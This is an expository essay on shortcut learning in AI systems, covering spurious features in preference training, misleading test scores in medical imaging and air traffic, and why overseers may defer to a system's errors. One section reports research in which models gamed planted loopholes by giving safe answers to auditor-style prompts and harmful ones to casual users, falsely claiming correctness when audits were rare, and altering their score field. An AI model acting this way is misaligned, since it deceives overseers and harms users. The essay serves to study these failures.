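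The two sets of ratings were only weakly related, so a feature's strength depends on the training method as well as on the feature. For probes, strength closely followed how much the feature changed the model's average internal activity, but this explained much less for fine-tuning. For some pairs of features, reversing the correlation also changed which one the classifier learned, and the researchers couldn't explain why. For example, a classifier trained on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained on confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones learned confidence.

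The work is informal. Language models wrote and labelled most of the passages, and AI tools carried out much of the research. The write-up gives about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct and a better-than-even chance that at least one conclusion is wrong.

### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a shortcut based on grammar. Questions about the same subject tend to share a grammatical structure, and a model can learn to associate that structure with the subject. In the paper's opening example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but it gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

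To test this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly available family of language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts, using either the trained pattern or a pattern belonging to another subject. They also tested versions that kept the trained pattern but used synonyms, antonyms or random words, and paraphrases with a new structure. The table shows the share of correct answers.

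| Parameters | Trained pattern | Pattern from another subject | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Accuracy fell by about half when questions used another subject's pattern, although the facts were the same. Replacing key words with their antonyms reverses a question's meaning, but the largest model still gave the trained answer 93% of the time. When random words replaced the key words, it did so only 13% of the time, so the nonsense question about Paris is a striking but unusual example.

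The evidence on widely used models is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of short texts fell from 0.69 on familiar patterns to 0.36 on unfamiliar ones. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the relevant data. They also classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly when it was used word for word, and as unfamiliar if the model failed, so some drop between the two groups is likely whatever its cause. They did not test models that reason step by step before answering, which is how most leading models now work.

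### Why preference training keeps spurious features

Developers usually train a language model further on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a separate reward model to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. People often pick answers that are longer or more agreeable, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports that reward models exploit length, an agreeable tone and flattery to achieve high scores.

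Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed this mathematically in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They describe each answer by a list of core and spurious features and subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. DPO then applies the logistic loss from the two-feature calculation to these differences. The first step is proportional to half the average difference in each feature, which is where the figures 0.5 and 1.35 came from. If preferred answers are longer on average, the first step already rewards length.

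Their first theorem concerns the point where training settles. Write *μ* for the average differences, Σ for the table of how the differences vary together, *θ* for the change in the weights, and *β* for a constant that sets how strongly DPO ties the model to its starting point. Training settles where

Σ*θ* = (2/*β*) *μ*

Solving this equation for the spurious features generally gives a nonzero weight if preferred answers have more or less of the spurious feature on average, or if the spurious feature varies together with a core one and picks up some of its weight. The equation describes the whole population of possible pairs, so the result does not come from a shortage of data. A second theorem bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best model for the conditions in which it is used. Adding pairs shrinks the part of the shortfall that comes from the limited sample, but not the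 part that comes from the change in conditions.

The proof assumes that the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that training changes it so little that the model never becomes confident about a pair, and that changing only the spurious features doesn't change people's preferences. The second theorem also assumes that the features and weights are limited in size and that conditions in use are not too far from those in training. The analysis covers DPO. It also covers the reward model in RLHF, because developers commonly fit it with the same loss, but not the later stage in which the language model learns from that reward.

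"Generally" also allows for exceptions. The two-feature calculation is an exception because its core feature accounts for every label, so the shortcut adds nothing. Data from people who judged by quality alone, exactly as the loss function assumes, would be very close to another exception. The theorem therefore matters most when surface features help predict people's choices beyond what the core features explain. That is likely in practice, since no model has a complete list of what makes an answer good.

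Moya and colleagues also ran experiments that their assumptions did not cover. When they trained a small neural network on preferences and then reversed the spurious correlation, its accuracy was about 25%, well below guessing, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. They also trained a language model with one billion parameters to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better choice, while details such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with it. The model was 92% accurate while the correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The data were artificial and the correlation in training was almost perfect, so these figures show that the effect occurs in real networks but not how large it is in commercial ones.

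### Shortcuts planted by the training environment

Developers also train language models by trial and error on tasks that a program scores automatically, such as writing code. A flaw in the task can create a shortcut. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four tasks with deliberate loopholes, which a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. In one, requests were written in one style when the model should behave safely and in another when unsafe answers were rewarded. The models learned to rely on the style, so they could pass an auditor's formally worded test and then give harmful answers to a user who wrote casually.

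This is a shortcut in the strict sense. In the other three tasks, models falsely claimed their answers were correct when audits were rare, wrote summaries to match a word-overlap measure, or altered the field that held their score. Those are closer to reward hacking, because the behaviour defeated the purpose of the task during training. For the style cue and the false claims, models first produced the rewarded behaviour by chance, and training then made it more common. According to IBM Research, models that had learned one exploit found others faster, and a model trained on the outputs of a cheating model also cheated more. The IBM article says models "consistently" learned to exploit the flaws, but the abstract of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* says "often". The researchers planted the loopholes, so the results do not show how many ordinary training tasks contain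 one.

### Larger models and more data

More data from the same source does not help once the sample is large enough to fit the pattern well. The two-feature calculation, the second theorem and the flat 25% in the network experiment all support this. The effect of data from different sources is less clear. A wider collection is more likely to include conflicting cases, but making them 5% of the data was enough in the linear model and not in the networks of Shah and colleagues.

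The evidence on model size is mixed. OLMo-2 handled paraphrases much better at 13 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but lost just as much accuracy when the sentence pattern came from another subject. In a model of 27 billion parameters, the ranking of text features stayed largely the same, although harmful advice competed better with the other features. At that size, telling the model which feature to classify by began to work for difficult features such as lying. IBM Research reports that exploits became more frequent as models grew more capable. The largest current models have far more parameters than any in these size comparisons, so these results don't rule out an improvement there.

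Some researchers expect scale to solve the problem eventually. A large model trained on varied text has to account for many patterns at once, and true causes may explain more of them than shallow associations would. Its training text also includes a great deal of human writing about cause and effect. The opposing argument is that variety cannot make up for a missing variable. Suppose a second air traffic service has equally dangerous busy crossings, but its controllers miss 1% of the conflicts there, compared with 0.2% in the crossing example. Its records show 5 losses in every 10,000 pairs at those crossings, while the original service's records show 1. A network trained on equal numbers of pairs from both would learn a rate of 3 in 10,000, which is wrong for both services.

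A larger network might use the route layout to identify which service a pair of aircraft came from, and so learn both recorded rates. Those rates would still be at least a hundred times lower than the 5% of pairs that lose separation when nobody intervenes, because neither service recorded how closely anyone was watching.

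## Why good test scores do not rule a shortcut out

Engineers usually choose held-out test examples at random, so an accidental relation between a feature and the answer is about as strong in the test data as in the training data. A rule that uses this relation is therefore right about as often on the test as in training, and it can score as well as a rule based on core features. The score fairly estimates how the model will do on more data from the same source, but it doesn't show which relations the model relies on.

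### The crossing score passes its test

Suppose the air traffic service in the crossing example holds out a tenth of its records, or 200,000 pairs of aircraft, half of them at busy crossing points. Controllers handled these pairs just as they handled the others, so the held-out records should contain about 10 losses of separation at the busy points and 20 elsewhere. The network's scores of 1 in 10,000 at the busy points and 1 in 5,000 elsewhere predict those numbers. Statisticians call such a model well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as its probabilities imply.

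Suppose a rival network had learned the true danger, which is the probability of a loss if nobody intervenes. It would predict 5,000 losses at the busy points and 1,000 elsewhere. The engineers would find 10 and 20, conclude that the rival was wrong by factors of 500 and 50, and reject it.

They would also choose the network that learned the shortcut over the one that learned the true danger if they looked only at how each ranks the pairs. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), which the asthma study also used to compare its models. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If both networks distinguish only busy crossings from other places, and ties count as half, the shortcut has an AUC of about 0.58 and the true danger about 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

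*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, because the best predictor on data from the training source has to use the misleading relation. One of its examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, possibly using information not in the photograph, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. In use, the network would have to assess lesions before any doctor had marked them.

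### The arithmetic of rare exceptions

In other tasks the data contain only a few conflicting cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is conflicting, a test of 10,000 cases holds about ten. A model that gets all ten wrong loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, its score typically varies by about 0.2 points by chance between random tests of that size, so the loss would go unnoticed.

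If only 1 case in 10,000 is conflicting, the test may not contain any. The probability of that is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The engineers would need about 30,000 test cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and a single error among 30,000 would hardly attract attention. Yet a system that handles a million cases a year would receive about a hundred such cases.

Conflicting cases can also become more common after the test. If their share rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5, a model that gets them all wrong loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy. The original test result would be the same whether or not the share later rose.

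### Different models with the same score

The two-feature calculation in the previous section gives the same weights every time because both weights start at zero. Neural networks start from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can end with different rules. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

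A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the idea. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate at which each infected person infects others and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. The early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first and less than 5% in the second. More precise counts from the same early days would hardly help to tell them apart.

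D'Amour and colleagues ran their main experiments on networks of the kind that companies put into products. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. All 50 were right on about 75.9% of ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. In another experiment, ten networks that looked for diabetic eye disease differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type.

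Their study of acute kidney injury comes closest to the crossing example. It used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals usually do routine blood tests in the morning, but staff may order extra ones at other times for patients they are worried about. The time and type of a test therefore partly reflect how closely staff were watching the patient. How closely staff are watching also matters in air traffic, but the crossing records don't include it. The researchers trained 15 models with nearly equal test scores, then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions about mostly different patients. The researchers caution that these cues are not purely administrative, since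 kidney function itself varies over the day.

Underspecification is in one way more hopeful than a structural failure. If models with equal scores rely on a shortcut to different degrees, engineers can look for one that relies on it less without losing accuracy on the ordinary test. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day scored as well as the original. Engineers have no such option with the crossing network, because any model that estimated the true danger more accurately would score worse on the service's records.

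### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

The pneumonia study mentioned earlier, in which networks could recognise a hospital by a metal token on the X-ray, shows how far a good test score can mislead. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The records listed pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

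A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the same combined test of Mount Sinai and NIH patients. When tested on each hospital separately, where recognizing the hospital could not help, the network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of its combined score therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart, which another network could do with more than 99.9% accuracy.

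To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

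As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the held-out score rose and the gap between it and the Indiana score widened. The drop in the Indiana score is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The original network, trained on all the data from both hospitals, scored at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on one hospital alone. Its held-out score gave a false impression of its quality, but there is no sign that combining the hospitals' data made it worse.

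The covid-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues, 2021) examined models that other researchers had presented as accurate detectors of the disease. Data on the new disease were so scarce, according to the Allen School, the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, that all the positive X-rays could come from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network could then succeed by recognising the collection. The team trained networks on data assembled in this way and tested them on held-out images and on images meant to represent new hospitals. The networks performed well on the held-out images and much worse on the others. The school says accuracy halved, but this is hard to interpret because it doesn't give the measure or the original figures.

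The team then used methods that highlight which parts of an image affect a network's output. These picked out text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position, as well as, or instead of, the lungs. Networks trained on a second collection, which came from a single region and seemed less likely to have this problem, also did worse on outside data. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

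Performance can also fall when the hospital stays the same. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a covid-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. The model's AUC was 0.76 on a set that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 on one that continued until January 2022. This difference alone doesn't show that the model relied on a shortcut, since the disease and the patients may have changed.

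### Averages that hide the worst cases

Testing in a new place can still give false reassurance if people look only at the average. In an invented example, model A is right for 95% of 9,000 patients at a new hospital and for 50% of the other 1,000, while model B is right for 89% of both groups. Model A has the higher average, 90.5% to 89%, even though it does no better than chance for the 1,000 patients.

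Salaudeen, Ghassemi and colleagues at MIT found that the model with the best average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data from a new setting, depending on the case. Jarvis describes their work, presented in December 2025, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to data from another. An algorithm called OODSelect then searched the new data for groups of examples on which the usual order of the models was reversed. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs. Engineers commonly assume that the models that do best on the original data will also do best in a new setting, even if all of them get somewhat worse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*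 had already challenged this assumption in 2022.

The researchers tried to separate these groups from examples that are simply hard to classify. But the algorithm searches for failures, so its percentages show how large a badly served group can be rather than the failure rate a hospital should expect from a typical model.

In air traffic communication, an average score can hide dangerous errors because it counts all errors alike. Controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots read them back so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight language models extract the actions and details from 500 instructions. The standard measure, F1, combines the share of details that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. It counts a wrong altitude no more heavily than a wrong name for the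 next control unit.

Chang and colleagues built a second measure from 40 controllers' ratings of how serious each kind of error would be. It multiplies the results for each detail, so correct minor details cannot offset a serious error. A model that misread "descend flight level 240" as 250, a mistake of 1,000 feet, scored 0.68 out of 1 on a weighted average but 0.02 on the new measure. The best model without extra help, GPT-5.4, scored 0.74 on F1 and 0.54 on the new measure, and it got every required action and detail right in only 44% of the instructions.

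The new formula is harsher by design, so the lower number alone doesn't prove that F1 overstates safety. Controllers' judgements are better evidence. Their acceptability ratings for 200 of the outputs had a correlation of 0.68 with the new measure and 0.44 with F1. The paper also reports a test on 1,000 readbacks, 700 with deliberate errors. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same F1 on the instructions (0.647 and 0.644) and judged whether a readback was correct about equally well (79% and 78%). But GPT-4o mini underrated the danger of 459 readbacks, compared with 49 for Qwen-Plus. The researchers wrote the readbacks to include each kind of error equally often, so these numbers are not error rates for live traffic.

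*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested 11 models on 1,000 radio transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. Accuracy varied widely between kinds of detail. The leading models often identified more than 94% of call signs correctly, while several weaker ones got fewer than a fifth of the runways right. Runways make up 68 of the 4,779 labelled words, so a measure that counted every word equally would fall by only 1.4 percentage points if a model missed them all. The transcripts were also cleaner than those a working system would receive. GPT-4o mini got the action and all critical details right in 16% of the clean transcripts, but in none of those that speech recognition software produced from the recordings.

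Both studies show that a model can have a respectable average score and still make errors that controllers consider serious, but neither shows that the models had learned shortcuts. Similarity scores can also be too low. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they reward resemblance to one correct transmission when several others may be equally valid.

### How far bigger and more varied tests help

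A larger test would have revealed some of these failures. It helps with rare exceptions if somebody examines them separately, but not when a misleading relation holds throughout the source. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can be the best possible, and nearly perfect, on the entire population its training data came from, yet fail on another population. In the crossing example, a test on twenty million pairs would only measure the two misleading rates more precisely.

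Testing on data from different sources helps more. The Indiana X-rays revealed a weakness that the held-out test had missed. Records from the second air traffic service in the previous section would give a similar warning, because they show five times as many losses at busy crossings as the crossing score predicts. But if engineers raised the score to match those records, it would still be far too low for a controller deciding whether to leave a pair of aircraft alone.

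A varied test works best when the misleading relation differs from place to place. Zech and colleagues warn that some relations come from medical practice that is the same everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled with that condition show the tube. A network that learned to detect the tube might pass tests at many hospitals and still miss an emergency patient who has not yet been treated. Similarly, any competent air traffic service will watch its most dangerous crossings closely, so adding more services to the test would not fix the main problem.

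People also have to know which differences to include. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. A search like the one at MIT can find groups that nobody thought of, but it needs correct answers for the new setting. For the crossing score, those answers would have to come from conflicts that controllers at busy crossings left alone. No service could let conflicts develop for a test, so engineers would have to create them in a simulator.

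## Hidden knowledge or hidden error

If an AI system is right more often than its supervisors, it must be right in some of the cases where they disagree. If it has also learned a shortcut, other disagreements will be errors caused by that shortcut. In both cases the supervisors see an answer that differs from their own, and the system's good record gives them a reason to accept it.

### How a good record protects an error

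The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system is right more often than its overseers.
2. It therefore sometimes disagrees with them and is right.
3. A shortcut also makes it disagree with them, and then it is wrong.
4. Overseers who see only the answers cannot tell these disagreements apart.
5. If they defer to the system because of its record, they will also defer to its errors.

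Whether the system is better depends on what people measure. In chess, game results show which player is better. In the crossing example, a controller who judged the true danger correctly would score as badly, when compared with the records, as the rival network in the previous section. The air traffic service would conclude that the system was better, when it was better only at a task that controllers don't have. Even a fair comparison gives only an average, which may not hold for every kind of case.

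When an AI system and its overseers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right. Cases where they agree count equally for both, so a system that is right more often overall must be right in most of the disagreements. This does not require hidden knowledge, meaning a true regularity that the system has learned and its overseers do not know. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists sheer computing power and new ways of reasoning about known facts as other possible sources of superhuman ability.

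A shortcut leads to disagreement only if the overseers judge by something else. If radiologists had also learned to associate one hospital's metal token with pneumonia, they would have agreed with the network and nobody would have noticed the mistake. When the system and its overseers disagree, a shortcut can look more impressive than a random error because it is consistent. The crossing score is low at every busy crossing, every day, and a real discovery that experts had missed would look just as consistent.

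Overseers can tell hidden knowledge from hidden error when they have evidence beyond the system's answers. A game of Go ends within hours and shows who was winning. But an air traffic controller who steps in early prevents the outcome that would have settled the question.

The conclusion depends on people applying an average record to a particular case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, makes this more likely, but careful people can do it too. A controller who knows nothing about the system's errors beyond its overall record should expect it to be right in most disagreements.

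### The disagreement calculation

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question about each pair of aircraft, such as whether the pair needs attention. It is right 99% of the time and the controller is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the shares of cases in which only one of them is right are

system only: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

controller only: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

They disagree in 5.9% of cases, and the system is right in 0.0495/0.059, or 84%, of those disagreements.

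Now suppose that in a subgroup of cases, a shortcut makes the system right only 40% of the time, while the controller is still right 95% of the time. Only the system is right in 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 of these cases, and only the controller is right in 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The system is therefore right in 0.02/0.59, or about 3%, of the disagreements. The controller sees the same thing as before, a system that is right 99% of the time overall giving a different answer.

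The table assumes that the subgroup makes up 1 case in 100 and that the system's overall accuracy, including the subgroup, is still 99%.

| | Ordinary cases | Shortcut cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Only the system is right | 4,930 | 20 | 4,950 |
| Only the controller is right | 380 | 570 | 950 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Disagreements in which the system is right | 93% | 3% | 84% |

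Nobody could discover the subgroup from the overall figures, 99% and 84%, because they would be the same if it didn't exist. Yet it accounts for 570 of the 950 cases in which a controller who deferred to the system would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Controllers would make 1,000 errors if they always followed the system and 5,000 if they always followed their own judgement. A controller who knows only these totals should follow the system. A controller who could also recognise the shortcut cases, and trusted the system in all others, would make only 450 errors.

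The errors probably aren't independent, since the same cases are often hard for both people and machines, but this hardly changes the result. However much their errors overlap, the system is right in at least 83% of all disagreements and in at most 8% of those in the subgroup.

### Two explanations for a low score

In the example of the busy crossing, a controller sees a pair of aircraft that seems to need watching, but the network gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing separation. The score might reflect a protective procedure that the controller has not considered. For instance, the airspace designers might have required one stream of traffic to cross at least 2,000 feet above the other. Aircraft that kept to their planned routes would then stay apart without instructions from a controller.

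Suppose this procedure reduced the share of pairs that would lose separation if left alone to 0.5%, half the rate elsewhere, and controllers missed 2% of the conflicts, as they do elsewhere. The recorded rate of loss is the product of these two numbers:

with the procedure: 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001

with close watching: 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001

The second line is the original crossing example. The network would give the same score in both situations, and that score would fit the records equally well. A controller who leaves the pair alone takes a risk of 1 in 200 if the procedure exists, but 1 in 20 if close watching explains the low rate.

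Trying the score out would be dangerous and would give weak evidence. At a risk of 1 in 20 per pair, a controller who left 13 pairs alone would have about an even chance of seeing no loss of separation (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), and might conclude that the score had been right.

### Move 37 and game four

The best-known example of hidden knowledge comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators. DeepMind said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Schut and colleagues call the move an exceptionally strong and novel idea, and use it as their main example of machine knowledge that humans lacked.

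Lee won the fourth game. His move 78 was also unexpected, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate did not drop sharply until around move 87. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have had little reason to stop trusting them before then.

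AlphaGo may not have learned a shortcut in the strict sense. Its search through possible continuations may instead have explored Lee's move too little. Researchers later found more systematic weaknesses in strong Go programs by deliberately attacking them. The two games still show that a program can make a brilliant move and a serious mistake with similar confidence, and that its record isn't enough to tell them apart.

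Schut and colleagues draw one circle for what humans know and another for what machines know, and they are interested in the part of the machine circle outside the human one. An error that a machine makes consistently isn't knowledge, so it belongs in neither circle, but to a person looking at the machine's answers it would look like knowledge that only the machine has. In Go, the result of the game eventually corrects that impression, but many other fields have no such test.

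### Sex predicted from the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could identify from these photographs whether a patient was male or female, which eye doctors had not known was possible. Its AUC was 0.97, meaning that if it were given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it would pick the man's correctly 97% of the time.

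The claim deserved suspicion at first because nobody had replicated it as of 2020, according to Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. Other teams have since replicated it, with weaker results. Korot and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93, but according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from an outside source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained on a mixed population of hospital patients and reached 0.80. A rule that only recognised something peculiar to one collection would be unlikely to perform this well across different collections. The lower scores suggest that part of the original performance may depend on the source of the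 photographs, though differences in the patients and the size of the training sets could also explain them.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such a network relies on. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes only, so that it could not use differences in how often men and women have eye diseases. Its AUC was 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another. They then used software to highlight the parts of each photograph that affected the network's answer, and to alter photographs so that the network rated them as more male or more female. The altered images suggested that men have more prominent blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

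The researchers used these pictures to form hypotheses rather than treating them as an explanation. They tested 14 hypotheses about measurable differences on 100 new photographs. Nine were supported, and they tested those again on another 400 photographs. Five were supported again: in men, the vessels were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

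Vessels had seemed to cover more of the whole retina in men than in women, with a *p*-value of 0.002, but in the second, larger set of photographs the average coverage was the same for both. The difference in the number of branching points remained, but fell from about one standard deviation to less than a third of one. Without the second set, Delavari and colleagues would have reported some differences that were not real and exaggerated others.

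They also taught the features to people. Before training, 26 eye doctors picked the male retina from a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice they were right 65.9% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such images did equally well. Everyone received both the instruction and the practice, which included 50 pairs with the correct answers shown, so the participants could have picked up some useful cues from the practice alone.

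This is good evidence that the network had found something real, but it explains only part of what the best networks can do. The AUC measures the same task these people did, choosing between two photographs, and their 66% is far below Poplin's 97%. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier analysis that reached 0.78 using measurements eye doctors already knew, such as the angles of the vessels. Delavari and colleagues object that this work tested about 40 measurements on the same data without allowing for chance matches. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the specific features behind the best predictions have still not been identified.

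### Beer drinking predicted from the knee

Other researchers deliberately chose a prediction that nobody would believe. They trained networks on knee X-rays from a large arthritis study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and the highlighted images that came with the predictions as spurious.

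The networks could exploit differences between X-ray machines and between clinics. Patients at different clinics may have different diets, so a network that recognises the clinic could use it to predict beer drinking without finding any sign of it in the knee. The researchers tried to remove such cues, with little success. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that when a network was prevented from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

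The retina and knee networks both find something in an image that specialists cannot see, and both come with pictures that seem to show where it is. Accuracy doesn't clearly separate them, since the retina network that Delavari and colleagues studied was only moderately accurate. People reject the beer result largely because it is implausible, but experts also found move 37 implausible. The better reasons for treating the two results differently are that researchers identified misleading cues in the knee images, and that other teams found the retinal signal in different groups of patients and linked it to measurable anatomy.

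Even the beer prediction might rest partly on a real association. A knee X-ray carries information about a patient's build, which may be associated with diet. A network that used this association might keep working at a new clinic, but its reliability would not show that drinking beer changes the knee.

### Sexual orientation and faces

The dispute over predicting sexual orientation from faces is about this gap between a prediction and its explanation. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, used photographs from an American dating site. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, their classifier correctly identified which man was gay 81% of the time. For women, it was right 71% of the time. People shown the same kinds of photograph were right 61% of the time for men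 and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that the results fitted a theory in which hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell (2018) offered a different explanation in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed on average in how often they wore make-up or glasses or had facial hair. They also argued that the angle of a self-portrait changes the apparent shape of the jaw and forehead. If they are right, the classifier had learned how people present themselves on dating sites, and those habits could change with fashion or differ in another country.

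John Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The classifier was right 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. When Leuner blurred the images so heavily that little more than colour and brightness remained, a new model was still right 63% of the time for men and 72% for women. Face shape can't explain much of that result. But Leuner also found that the models' predictions did not depend on deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle, so the factors the critics listed do not fully explain the results either.

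The prediction therefore replicated on photographs of the same kind, but its cause remained uncertain. Researchers could not separate biology from self-presentation by testing more dating photographs, because both would be present in those too. To test the biological claim, they would need photographs taken under uniform conditions, with no make-up, styling or choice of pose. They would also have to rule out other differences between the groups. Such a classifier could endanger people in countries that punish homosexuality, whatever its predictions are based on.

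### Real features or artefacts

A more technical debate is about whether networks can learn real features that people cannot see. It began with adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a network change its answer. Many researchers had treated these as a defect. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes alter patterns that are invisible to people but do help predict what an image shows.

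In their main experiment, they changed each photograph in a collection very slightly so that a trained network put it in a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", even though any person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On a standard collection with ten classes, the new network was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible contents of the training pictures did not match their labels, so the tiny changes must have contained information that a network can use to recognise real cats, for example.

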